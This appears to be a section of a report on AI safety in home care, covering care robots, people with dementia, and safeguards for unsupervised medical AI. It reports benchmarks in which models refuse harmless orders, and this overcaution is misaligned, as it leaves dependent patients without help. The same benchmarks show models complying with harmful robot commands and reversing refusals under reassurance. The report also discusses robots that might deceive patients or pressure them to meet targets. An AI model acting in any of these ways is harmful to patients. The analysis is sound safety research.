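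The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include emergency triage systems and AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Their makers will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. But lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). ChestLink must still meet the medical device rules in the meantime.

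Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to claim compensation. A new directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A product does not have to be a medical device, so the directive could cover a general chatbot that the device rules do not.

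## What new dangers arise when the machine is a robot in someone's home?

A chatbot's mistake can hurt a patient only if somebody acts on it. A robot can act on its own mistake before anyone notices, by moving, handing over a pill or staying where it is. It can also injure someone when its judgement is right, for instance by knocking over a patient who needed its help.

### What care robots do in homes in 2026

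Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire, has a brain injury and dementia. Several times a day, a robot that he and his wife Brenda call Robbie rolls into the living room and asks whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a workout video. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash once he is in the bathroom. Robbie is a Stretch 4, a model that went on sale in May for nearly $30,000 (O'Brien, 2026, *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*). The robot can hold out a bottle of water with its telescoping gripper and help someone read the small print on a prescription bottle.

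The robot is a product, but the care routine is part of a university research project. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* describes a further aim for the robot to alert a remote carer if a patient hasn't taken a medicine after several prompts. This was still a plan when the university announced the grant.

| Task | On sale | Experimental |
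|---|---|---|
| Reminders and company | Voice-controlled speakers, tabletop companions such as ElliQ | Stretch 4 with a care routine written for one person |
| Monitoring | Home sensors and wearable alarms | A robot that combines sensor readings and decides when to call a carer |
| Dispensing medicine | Boxes that release pills at set times | A mobile robot that brings the pills and checks that the person takes them |
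| Fetching | Stretch 4 | Humanoid robots that do general housework |
| Lifting people | Hoists that a carer operates | Robots such as Robear, a Japanese prototype that lifts patients into bed |

O'Brien reported in June that humanoids were still far from useful in most homes, and that a robot that tripped and fell could injure a person with limited mobility. Yet people want help with some of the most physical tasks. Older people want robots to prevent falls, and carers want help moving people, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026).

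### What a body adds

A home robot can act on a mistake, or fail to act, without leaving any advice that someone else might notice. Suppose a man tells his robot that he has taken his blood pressure tablet, and the robot mishears him and hands him a second dose. If a chatbot had made the same mistake, he or his daughter could have read its advice and questioned it. A robot can also fail to help, for example by classifying a woman on the floor as resting and going back to its charger.

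Other hazards are physical and unrelated to diagnosis. A robot that correctly recognises that someone needs the toilet can still drop her on the way. A gripper strong enough to open a jar can crush a finger, and a robot parked in a dark corridor can trip someone.

Stopping a home robot does not always remove the danger. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, warn that people can't necessarily correct or oversee a machine that acts directly on the world. They note that a surgical robot can injure or kill a patient by powering down during an operation. A home robot that shuts down halfway through lifting a man out of bed leaves him hanging or lets him fall. A robot that supports someone's weight therefore needs a safe way to finish or reverse what it has started.

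The robot's presence may also affect how far people rely on it. Brenda Marquis used to be afraid to leave her husband alone for long. She can now go shopping or to a mahjong game because, she told O'Brien, "Robbie's gonna take care of him." One couple's experience can't show whether people trust a robot more than a speaker that gives the same reminders. But whatever the source of her confidence, she will probably leave him alone with the robot more often if it seems to work well, which makes it more likely that she will be out when it fails.

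### What the home adds

Hospital robots usually work on level floors, in good light and on a maintained network. In a house, a rug or a cable can stop the wheels, and the camera can miss a step on a dim landing. A visitor may answer a question meant for the patient. If the internet connection fails, the robot may lose access to the model that interprets speech, the remote carer, or both.

Pets and children also move after the robot has planned its route, and a plan to avoid them can fail even when they stay still. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated kitchen where the instruction was to close a microwave while a cat sat in the door's path. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the risk when it was only asked about the situation. When it controlled the robot arm, it planned to avoid the cat but closed the door and hit the cat.

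When something goes wrong with a hospital robot, a nurse is usually close enough to hear. Brenda Marquis uses a motorised wheelchair, so she would probably struggle to lift her husband or a fallen robot. When she is out, a remote carer could speak to him or call an ambulance, but could not pick him up.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot deals with three episodes a day, such as a missed meal, a missed pill or a call for help. In this invented example, it detects the need 98% of the time, understands the reply 95% of the time and picks the right action 97% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the robot handles about 90% of episodes correctly (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97). It fails about twice a week, or more than 100 times a year.

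Most of these failures would be trivial, such as a late reminder to drink water. But if one in 100 were serious, each such robot would have about one serious failure a year.

The steps may also share causes of failure. A loud television could make the robot miss a call for help and then misunderstand the reply. If failures overlapped as much as possible, the robot would succeed in 95% of episodes, the rate of its weakest step, and would fail about once a week instead of twice. Shared causes can reduce the number of failed episodes, but they also make backups much less useful. A remote check that normally catches 90% of the robot's failures would catch fewer if the same problem affected both the robot and the check.

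| Arrangement | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|
| No check | About 2 a week |
| Check that fails independently of the robot | About 1 every five weeks |
| Half of the robot's failures come from a lost connection, which also disables the check | About 1.1 a week |

In the last row, the check is as good as before when it is working, but it has no effect on the half of the failures that happen while it is offline.

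An illness can cause both failures. A stroke may leave a woman on the floor, outside the camera's view, and slur her speech, so the robot is less likely to detect the problem and less likely to understand her if it does. The 98% and 95% figures might be accurate for ordinary days but far too high for the day of the stroke.

Multiplying the rates at which a model's plans are workable and safe can still give a good estimate of how often they are both. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 language models on written robot tasks, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced a workable plan for 99.6% of the tasks but avoided the danger in only 71.6%. Multiplying the two gives 71.3%, close to the measured share of about 71% that were both workable and safe. The same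 calculation closely matched the other models' results. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are old, but they show how a robot can be almost perfect at completing tasks and still be dangerous.

### Tests of robots run by language models

Robbie follows a programmed routine, which the couple keep on their wall. Researchers have used general-purpose models to control robot arms, which could let a robot respond to requests that nobody has programmed. Their tests measure what might go wrong with such a robot, not how Robbie performs.

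Chang and colleagues gave twelve models that can interpret images 91 household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm, so the right response was always to decline. Some instructions sounded harmless, such as turning on a stove, and others were obviously dangerous. With plainly worded instructions, the models caused harm in 37.5% of episodes and declined for safety reasons in 28.9%. In most of the rest, they failed at the task. The researchers also reworded each instruction to disguise the danger or give an everyday reason for the request, but this hardly changed the overall result. The table shows selected models' results with the reworded instructions.

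| Model | Called the instruction risky when only asked | Declined when controlling the robot | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% |

Qwen3-VL-235B looks safe in the last column only because it failed at almost everything. The same is true of models trained specifically to move robot arms, which almost never declined tasks. Training one of these, π0.5, on harmless versions of the tasks raised its harm rate from 19% to 35% because it became better at doing what it was told.

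The results for medicines and cleaning products matter most for care robots. When told to put a closed container next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten, the models did so in 61% of episodes and mentioned the hazard in only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 took care not to touch a baby but still placed medicine next to it. The simulator recorded harm whenever the container ended up in the dangerous place, whether or not a real baby would have opened it. The 61% is therefore the rate of hazards created, and the rate of poisonings would be much lower.

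#### Do the best models behave more safely?

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models the same eleven tasks, both as chat questions and as jobs for a simulated robot arm. For the five household tasks, the rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% in chat to 52% in the simulator. Across all eleven tasks, the whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no clear trend.

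Other tests are less reassuring about the leading commercial models. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 39% of Chang and colleagues' episodes. The difference may be due to the tasks. Alt's models could often consult labels, written records or household notes, and they could talk to the person in charge, while the models in the other test had to find the danger in camera images.

Commercial models were also less cautious when controlling a physical robot than when answering in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a screwdriver into a toaster. The models refused 72% of the requests in text but only 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the robot's grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when controlling the robot. In 21 trials, Claude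 Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed, and in 18 of them it still tried to pour the two together. The drop in refusals is too large to dismiss, although the exact percentages mean little with only five tasks, each in a single wording.

Reassurance can also lead a model to reverse a correct refusal. When a model declined one of Alt's tasks, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without adding information about the hazard. The models then complied in 10% of cases in chat and 22% when they controlled a robot, usually after the first reassuring remark. This resembles the effect of a friend's reassurance on ChatGPT Health's triage. At home, the remark might come from a tired carer who wants the job done. The two GPT models never reversed a refusal in 1,131 episodes.

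#### Orders that would harm a patient

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 openly harmful orders in a simulated patient room, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. On average, the models responded unethically to 54% of the orders. The median was 24% for commercial models and 73% for open-weight ones. Orders to delay an emergency response were among those the models refused least often, perhaps because ignoring an alarm sounds less violent than pushing a patient out of bed. Extra training on medical material did not significantly improve safety overall.

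The newest of these models date from April 2026, and newer models tended to do better, so current ones may be safer. The researchers judged the models' plans and assumed the robot would carry them out correctly. A real robot might fail at some of the harmful actions and cause other harm by accident.

Making a model more cautious can make it refuse harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless orders in the same test. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused 7% of them at first and 96% with a reminder to behave responsibly in its instructions. These refusals can also cause harm, for example when a person who can't walk to the kitchen depends on the robot to bring water.

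Simpler changes may help without making a robot useless. Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, and harm fell from 37% to 30% of episodes. When models declined a task, they did so before the arm moved in 88% of cases. They may therefore do worse when a danger appears halfway through a task, such as a child walking in, than they did in these mostly static scenes.

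### Recorded injuries

Some well-documented recent injuries happened at public shows in China. In November 2025, a humanoid robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip during a demonstration. Staff had misjudged the safe distance. In March 2026, a boy crossed a safety line at a shopping centre in Linyi, and a robot performing martial arts struck him with its leg. The rental company said the robot could not stop a movement once it had received the command, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

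These two cases can't provide an injury rate for homes. The robots were performing vigorous kicks, whereas a care robot should move slowly and limit its force. But both shows had staff on site, and the one at the shopping centre also had a cordon. Most homes have no staff or cordon to stop a child from running up to a robot.

Insurers lack data too. A lawyer told Yicai that China has almost no past claims for intelligent robots, so insurers can't set premiums accurately. Models and hardware also change quickly, so old accident rates are a poor guide to the next robot.

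*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards also lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer examined cybersecurity, which matters because someone who takes over a robot remotely can use its cameras and arm inside the home.

### What people hope for and what robots have delivered

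For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with experience working in healthcare in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Each watched short videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or supported walking. Average overall ratings ranged from 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. Both the American group and the combined Mexican and Chilean group rated the walking aid highest. The American group rated the robot that helped patients into bed lowest.

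Respondents hoped that robots would reduce workload and back injuries, and give patients more independence. One wrote of the bed robot, "I would only be afraid of it hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning." Another expected to save little time because a carer would still have to watch the whole lift. Respondents rated their intention to use the robots at 3.5 to 4.9 out of 7, much lower than their approval, although some may have expected their employers not to buy one.

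These are forecasts by people who had watched a video, and most of the tasks were set in hospitals. The Marquises have used a robot at home. Brenda Marquis says Robbie has freed her from hours of daily work and cut her expenses, and her husband says it "set me free almost". They had struggled to find enough home care staff, so the alternative to the robot was often no help. Still, they are one household in a research project, and their experience doesn't show how many others would benefit.

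The claim that home robots reduce medication errors is based mainly on expectation. Londoño and colleagues cite a Brazilian study by Churata and colleagues in which carers of older people saw robots as useful for managing medicines but worried about their reliability. A robot's reminders could plausibly prevent missed doses. To show that errors fall overall, a trial would have to count missed doses and doses that patients took twice or at the wrong time.

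The benefit also depends on who would otherwise be there. Suppose a man forgets ten of his 21 meals, pills and other tasks each week. If he lives alone, a robot that correctly handles 90% of the forgotten tasks would reduce that to about one, provided it fails only by missing reminders and never causes extra doses. But if his wife used to stay at home and catch all ten, and now goes out because she trusts the robot, he will miss about one more task each week than before. Her free time may be worth that if the task is drinking a glass of water, but not if it is taking insulin.

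## What changes when the patient has dementia or another cognitive impairment?

Dementia weakens the patient's own judgement, which is the last check on a machine's advice when no clinician reviews it. A man with dementia may describe last week's symptoms as today's, or may follow a wrong instruction because he has forgotten what his doctor told him.

### When the patient cannot check the advice

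Much medical advice is conditional, as were most of the chatbots' prose answers in the Macquarie tests. Advice such as "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" works only if the person remembers it, notices the change and realises that the advice now applies, perhaps hours later. For someone who forgets a conversation within minutes, it has the same effect as advice to stay at home.

With medicines, there is also a danger that people will take a dose twice. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot called Pepper, programmed to help people with dementia take their pills. The robot starts with a spoken reminder, adds pointing if necessary, and can lead the person to the bottle and talk them through each step. It ends the routine when the person confirms that they have taken the medicine. But a woman with dementia may sincerely say that she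 hasn't taken a tablet she took an hour ago, or that she has taken one she put down to answer the phone. A sensor in the pillbox could show that a tablet had been removed, but not that she had swallowed it.

The researchers haven't yet tested the robot on this problem. Their participants were 12 healthy adults, who had to find an empty pill bottle and open it. They found it in about 30 seconds with the robot's guidance and 92 seconds on their own. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the guided search came second. Even these healthy adults found the robot's recording buttons confusing.

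*AI-Care* (2026) describes a voice assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease that answers questions about medicines and allergies from records a carer has checked. This should prevent a language model from inventing a dose, but the answer can still be wrong if the carer forgot to update the record. A list of prescribed drugs also doesn't show whether the patient has already taken today's doses.

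Patients' abilities also change from hour to hour. In interviews for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), 14 family carers and professionals described confusion that comes and goes through the day. One relative said that people read a clock showing the day and time, then forget it straight afterwards. If a patient is confused at night but lucid at breakfast, a robot that always defers to him will accept a mistaken refusal of insulin at night, and one that always overrules him will override his sensible decisions in the morning. A patient's ability also depends on the question, since someone who can't name the month may still be able to say that his hip hurts.

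A chatbot may not notice that its user is impaired. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025), lay people and language models judged from transcripts whether a speaker had dementia. Both tended to mistake people with dementia for healthy speakers, and the models did so especially when the language was fluent. Tests of medical chatbots on simulated patients are unlikely to expose this weakness, because most simulated patients have stable cognition and seldom repeat or contradict themselves, according to *DemMA* (2026), which describes a simulated patient with dementia. Such tests therefore probably underestimate the error rates for people with dementia.

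### Illness that looks like dementia

Suppose a talkative woman with dementia becomes silent and stops eating. She may have an infection, a painful tooth or a reaction to a new drug. She may also have delirium, a sudden confusion, usually from another illness, that needs urgent attention. Delirium develops over hours or days, whereas most dementia worsens over months or years, so the speed of the change is one of the best clues for telling them apart.

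A chatbot that knows only that a patient has dementia and seems confused tonight can't judge how quickly she changed. Her daughter can, but she may also mislead the chatbot. People with dementia often become restless late in the day, which carers call sundowning, but a urinary infection can also cause restlessness in the evening. If the daughter types "she's always like this in the evening", the chatbot may accept the explanation, much as a friend's reassurance swayed ChatGPT Health in borderline cases.

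A home robot may have an advantage here because it can compare a person's behaviour today with last week's. Akinrintoyo and Salomons recommend that robots look for departures from a person's routine. But they want the robot to recognise disorientation and respond gently, which is a different task from recognising illness. A robot that coaxes a woman back to bed every night may conceal the infection that is making her get up. If it also updates its model of her normal routine every week, it may treat a slow decline as normal.

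### The needs-driven behaviour model

*Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots* (Cooney, Pashami and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a robot should look for the need behind a behaviour. It adapts a model published by nursing researchers in 2005, in which a cause creates a need and the unmet need produces the behaviour. If carers treat only the behaviour, the need remains and new behaviours appear.

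In one example, a woman with cognitive impairment has painful arthritis. She needs pain relief, but her behaviour shows only agitation. A drug for anxiety may calm her for a while, but her joints still hurt. She might then start to resist getting dressed, which looks like a separate problem. The drug may also make her too drowsy to show that she is in pain.

The robot would work through five steps:

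1. It starts with a map of likely causes, needs and behaviours, adapted to the person because symptoms differ so much.
2. It asks an open question such as "How are you?", or reads a diary, and looks for emotional statements and their topics. Facial expressions or body heat could provide further clues.
3. If something seems wrong, it asks narrower questions, starting with the most urgent possibilities. It weighs the value of another answer against the risk of losing the person's attention.
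4. It responds to the need, and may match the person's mood or offer a pleasant distraction, but should not hide the truth.
5. Over many sessions, it checks whether the pattern has changed, which may reveal that the disease has progressed or that the care isn't working.

The second step is the most likely to fail because it relies heavily on what the person says. A woman who can no longer find the word for pain may say she is fine. Even if the robot identifies pain as the cause, it can't tell arthritis from a broken hip without an examination.

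#### Mistreatment and accountability

Cooney and colleagues fear that robots could mistreat patients both by mistake and deliberately. Mistakes become more likely when people expect too much of a machine that looks human. As examples of deliberate mistreatment, they imagine a robot that has to finish its tasks on time while a patient obstructs it, or one that keeps a patient healthy by forbidding most of her choices. They also expect robots to lie, for instance by promising a family visit to cheer someone up, or by exaggerating the success of a treatment that the robot's owner sells.

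A robot can mistreat a patient without malice or emotions. If its maker measures it by the number of pills taken on schedule, it may pressure a frightened patient to take them because that raises the number. A person could also direct the mistreatment, which seems a more immediate worry because language models accepted harmful orders in Nakao and Takemoto's simulated patient room.

Cooney and colleagues propose using reports, audits and deterrents to hold robots to account. Robots would record their care on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite, and suppliers would disclose each robot's ethical rules and known risks. Independent sensors in the home would check for signs of harm, such as a patient who is injured or cold. Regulators could ban dangerous software. Limits on how much a robot can learn would make it easier to hold its maker responsible.

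The independent sensors are the most useful of these, because a ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the robot records a painkiller as given but the patient spat it out, the record is wrong even though nobody can alter it. The team's oddest suggestion is that a robot that can value its own survival might serve more faithfully if its owner would delete it when its patient died. This would give the robot a reason to keep the patient alive, but also a reason to lock her in.

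None of this has been tested clinically. The team built a demonstration in which a Baxter robot used a simple word-based program to recognise a person's emotional state and respond. They did not test whether the model finds hidden pain in people with dementia, or whether the accountability measures prevent mistreatment.

### How far should a machine intervene?

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked 34 people in the United States whether a "bot" should intervene in people's daily lives. Sixteen were older adults who considered themselves healthy. The other 18 were nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and the relative who supported them. Most participants came from senior centres in poorer areas. They saw short illustrated stories in which a bot intervened, for example by reporting overspending to a spouse or contradicting a woman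 who had played down her unsafe driving, and then discussed whether it should have done so.

The healthy participants mostly wanted a bot that stayed in the background and followed instructions. Many didn't want one yet, and some feared that accepting help would make decline more likely. People with memory problems wanted it to take a more active part, and some hoped it would speak for them when they no longer could. One woman suggested naming the bot in her legal papers, alongside her end-of-life wishes. Relatives welcomed the help, but several wanted to make the final decision themselves.

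A bot can represent someone's wishes only if it learned them before the person's decline, but that is when people are least willing to have one. The study can't show what people would accept in practice, because nobody used a real bot. Only one participant had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, and everyone was well enough to consent, so the answers may not hold for someone with advanced dementia.

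#### The locked door

In one story, Veronica goes shopping and leaves Felix, her husband of 51 years, at home. Felix has memory problems and has wandered off several times, though someone has always found him. When he walks to the front door, the bot locks it. He tries the handle and can't get out, and the bot messages Veronica that he tried to leave. The published results don't include any participant's reaction to this story, and the story doesn't mention fire.

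The case for locking the door is that Felix could walk into traffic or get lost in the cold. A few safe returns are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If he tried to leave five times a year while Veronica was out, and one unaccompanied walk in 100 ended in a serious injury, then without the lock he would be seriously injured about once every 20 years.

The lock would prevent those injuries but could cause others. Felix doesn't know why the door won't open, so he may panic, fall while pulling at it or climb out of a window. On these invented figures, the lock does more physical harm than good if more than one in 100 of his attempts to get out ends in an equally serious injury. That comparison leaves out the fear and humiliation of being trapped, which he might feel every time. Depending on the country, locking him in may also be illegal.

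Fire is much rarer but more likely to kill him. Suppose Veronica is out for 150 hours a year, one home in 300 has a serious fire each year, and a fire is three times as likely in any hour when Felix is alone. The chance of a serious fire starting while she is out would then be about one in 6,000 a year. A lock that opens when a smoke alarm sounds or the power fails would remove much of this danger, if the lock and the alarm both work. The risk of fire therefore rules out a lock that can't open automatically, but it doesn't settle whether to lock the door at all.

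Felix may also have a good reason to leave that no sensor detects. He may smell gas, or feel a pain in his chest and want the neighbour. Veronica would receive the same message as if he were wandering. If a bot spoke to Felix and also rang Veronica so that she could talk to him, she might find out why he was leaving. One professional carer whom Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed suggested a similar approach for the night, when the robot could tell the person that it's dark outside and not yet time to get up. Talking to Felix may not stop him if he is determined to leave, but it doesn't trap him.

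Felix's wishes matter as well. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives and other groups agreed that a resident could refuse a therapy session even if the robot encouraged him to go. Missing a therapy session does little harm, so a refusal is easy to respect. The choice was harder when a resident's independence conflicted with his safety, and the researchers urged designers to look for ways to protect both. If Felix had agreed to the lock while he still understood the risks, Veronica would have a stronger case for using it, but she still wouldn't know whether he was safe behind the door today.

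### Consent, deception and privacy

A person with dementia may agree to have a robot and later forget what it is. If it then rolls towards her in a dark hallway, she may be frightened and fall. Someone therefore needs to explain the robot to her again, and her family needs to notice if she starts to object.

Deception can be dangerous when it leads someone to overestimate what a robot can do. A woman with dementia who believes a robotic seal understands her may tell it that her chest hurts and assume she has asked for help. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants. Thirteen described how staff or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In five, they encouraged the belief that it was alive, for example by saying it loved the person. In eight, they explained that it was a machine or took a neutral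 approach, and some studies did both. None of the 26 reported telling participants the truth afterwards.

In 20 of the 22 studies that reported whether anyone else was present, a carer, researcher or student was there and could step in. When a robot is alone with someone at home, nobody can step in, so even a kind lie can put the person at risk. For example, a woman who is told that her daughter is coming soon may go outside to wait.

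Carers told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that correcting a confused person often makes the person angry or overwhelmed, so the carers sometimes leave a mistake alone. One carer thought that people might accept a correction more easily from a computer. For safety, it makes sense to correct only mistakes that could hurt someone, so a man who wrongly thinks it is Tuesday doesn't need correcting unless he takes a weekly tablet on Tuesdays.

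Privacy affects safety because people who feel watched may hide their symptoms. A woman with memory problems in the storyboard study worried that the bot would "rat you out" by telling her children about her driving. If she expects it to report every lapse, she may stop mentioning dizziness too. But a robot without a camera can't see that she has fallen, and it can't hear her call if she has switched off its microphone. The family has to decide which information is worth collecting, ideally while she can still take part in the decision.

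### Relatives as supervisors

When no clinician supervises the machine, a relative usually has to. Relatives know the patient's habits and may notice a subtle change that a visiting doctor would miss. But they may not know that sudden drowsiness can be as worrying as agitation, and when they are out, they see only what the machine sends them.

Some relatives also need help themselves. In the storyboard study, five of the nine supporting relatives reported memory problems of their own, and their ages ranged from 20 to 80. An 80-year-old husband who gets a message to check his wife's tablets may also forget to do it.

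Nights are particularly difficult. Eight of Akinrintoyo and Salomons' 14 interviewees raised them as a problem, and one said a person could get from bed to the front door unnoticed. Six carers wanted a prompt, direct alert when they needed to step in, and one preferred a phone call. But carers also need sleep, and one mental health practitioner hoped a robot could persuade the person to go back to bed without waking anyone.

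How well this works depends on how often the system raises false alarms. Akinrintoyo and Salomons cite a system that used GPS tracks to detect when older people had become disoriented. It caught about 95% of cases and raised false alarms less than 3% of the time. Suppose a home system did equally well with a man who gets up twice a night and tries to leave the house six times a year. It would wake his wife about 28 times a year, and 22 of those alerts would be false. She could probably tolerate that. If the false alarm rate were 20%, she would get about three alerts a week, and only one in 27 would be real. She might well silence her phone, and then she would miss the real alerts too.

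Relatives can also be too reluctant to intervene. One participant in the storyboard study described her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who had knocked off about four wing mirrors and would not stop driving. Her children apparently said nothing, and she stopped only when a mechanic refused to pass her car at its inspection. Other relatives may take too much control. Another participant had a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend didn't dare object in case she lost her son's love.

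A robot that simply obeys the relative would help the first family only if somebody in it was willing to act, and it could make the second patient's position worse. If the robot obeys the patient instead, it may help her hide a danger. When a mother says that her stomach hurts and her son says that she always complains, somebody has to examine her, because the robot can't settle the disagreement by choosing whom to obey.

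### Trials with people who have dementia

Most trials have tested robots as company or therapy, not as a substitute for clinical judgement. In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including children. Fourteen trials involved people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and only two of the 34 took place in homes or the community. The robots produced a small to moderate improvement in a broad range of psychological and behavioural symptoms, but this result usually lost statistical significance when the reviewers left out a single trial. They concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

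*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found more positive results for agitation and anxiety, but no significant effect on cognition, depression or quality of life. Both reviews estimated similar improvements in agitation, about a third of a standard deviation, but Kim and Jeon used a more cautious method for small numbers of trials, and their result was not significant. Neither review's main results include wrong doses, missed illnesses or injuries, so a robot could do well on these measures and still be unsafe.

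Some trials have found improvements in thinking. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a review from July 2026, includes a trial of 66 people in which those who used a Korean robot called PIO gained an average of 3.9 points on a standard cognitive test. In two other trials, robot-led training did about as well as usual care or training led by a person. The review found little evidence on voice systems, though a telephone service improved memory among 80 users without changing their attention or language. The PIO trial, described in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, excluded people who could not communicate because of severe impairment, and these are also the people least able to report a machine's mistake.

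*Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) came closer to unsupervised use at home. Nine people who had dementia but could still give informed consent each kept a robot for a week. It offered half an hour of conversation and memory activities each day. Participants completed 31 sessions, and four asked to keep the robot longer. One man mentioned riding a motorcycle, which his daughter had never known about. However, the robot's replies often seemed scripted, and one woman withdrew over privacy concerns.

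Participants used the robot on 26 of a possible 63 days. The most common reasons for missed sessions were the lack of an available carer (ten) and technical failures (eight). One woman could not make the swiping movement that unlocked the tablet. Henry, who was 98 and lived alone, never used the robot because his children visited only occasionally. Gideon was the most enthusiastic user, with eight sessions, but he lost two days when he unplugged the system. Missing two days of memory games did him no harm, but if the robot had been managing his insulin, the same mistake could have put him in hospital.

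## What safeguards could do the clinician's work?

A clinician asks about what the patient left out, admits when she is unsure and calls for help when she needs it. Afterwards she may check that the patient followed her advice, and she sometimes learns that she was wrong. When a machine works alone, other safeguards have to do each of these things.

| Clinician's task | Substitute | Evidence that it works |
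|---|---|---|
| Asks further questions | Required questions before any advice | Weak for chatbots |
| Admits uncertainty | Declining to answer | Good for one X-ray system, poor for chatbots |
| Calls a colleague | Escalation to a human | Better when the handover is automatic than when the patient must arrange it |
| Checks that the patient followed the advice | Follow-up message or call | Very little for chatbots |
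| Learns of her mistakes | Reports from patients and hospitals | Weak, since few errors reach the developer |

### Questions, follow-up and error reports

Telling a chatbot to ask questions first may not be enough. When researchers gave models that instruction in the case of the vomiting patient, none of three runs revealed the diabetes. A developer could instead program the system to require anyone who reports vomiting to answer a question about diabetes before it gives any advice. Doctronic's system asks set questions like this before it renews a prescription. But a fixed list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and every extra question gives a tired or frightened person another reason to give up.

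A chatbot could also send a message the next morning to ask whether the patient went to hospital or feels worse. The message costs little to send, but someone who has collapsed won't reply, so staff would have to phone everyone who doesn't answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, the system gave 8,920 of them the all-clear. If a tenth of those ignored the message, staff would have to make 892 calls. At five minutes each, that is about 74 hours of work a day to find any of the ten missed patients who had not replied. A service could save time by phoning only the users with worrying symptoms, but some of the ten would have described symptoms that didn't sound worrying.

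Error reports mostly help later patients. Hospitals could ask patients who arrive late with a stroke or a heart attack whether they had consulted a chatbot, and developers could let users send conversations to a safety body. That body should be independent because a company has reasons to dismiss complaints, as Babylon dismissed those of its critic.

### Declining to answer

Declining to answer helps only if the system's uncertainty tends to be higher in the cases it would get wrong. Suppose a chatbot would get ten of 100 emergencies wrong, and it declines to answer 20. If the 20 are chosen at random, it avoids about two of the ten errors. It might avoid eight if it declines the cases where its uncertainty is highest and that uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

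ChestLink is closer to the good case, because it leaves most normal X-rays to a radiologist and seldom clears an abnormal one. ChatGPT Health is closer to the random case, because its average confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong. A developer could put the same question to a chatbot several times and make it decline to answer when the answers differ. This would catch some errors, but it would have done little for ChatGPT Health's asthma patient, because repeating a question doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes almost every time.

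When a system refuses to assess a patient, it should also tell the patient whom to contact and how soon. A man with chest pain who reads only "I can't assess this" is no better off than before, and he may even take it as a sign that nothing is obviously wrong.

### When should a machine send the patient to a human?

The answer depends on how likely a serious illness is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is seriously ill. Let *C1* be the harm from an unnecessary referral, including the fright, the journey and the loss of the clinician's time, and let *C2* be the harm from missing a serious illness. Assume a correct decision does no extra harm.

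If the machine refers the patient, the referral is unnecessary with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C1*. If it reassures the patient, the expected cost is *pC2*. Referral is the cheaper choice when *pC2* > (1 − *p*)*C1*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C1*/(*C1* + *C2*)

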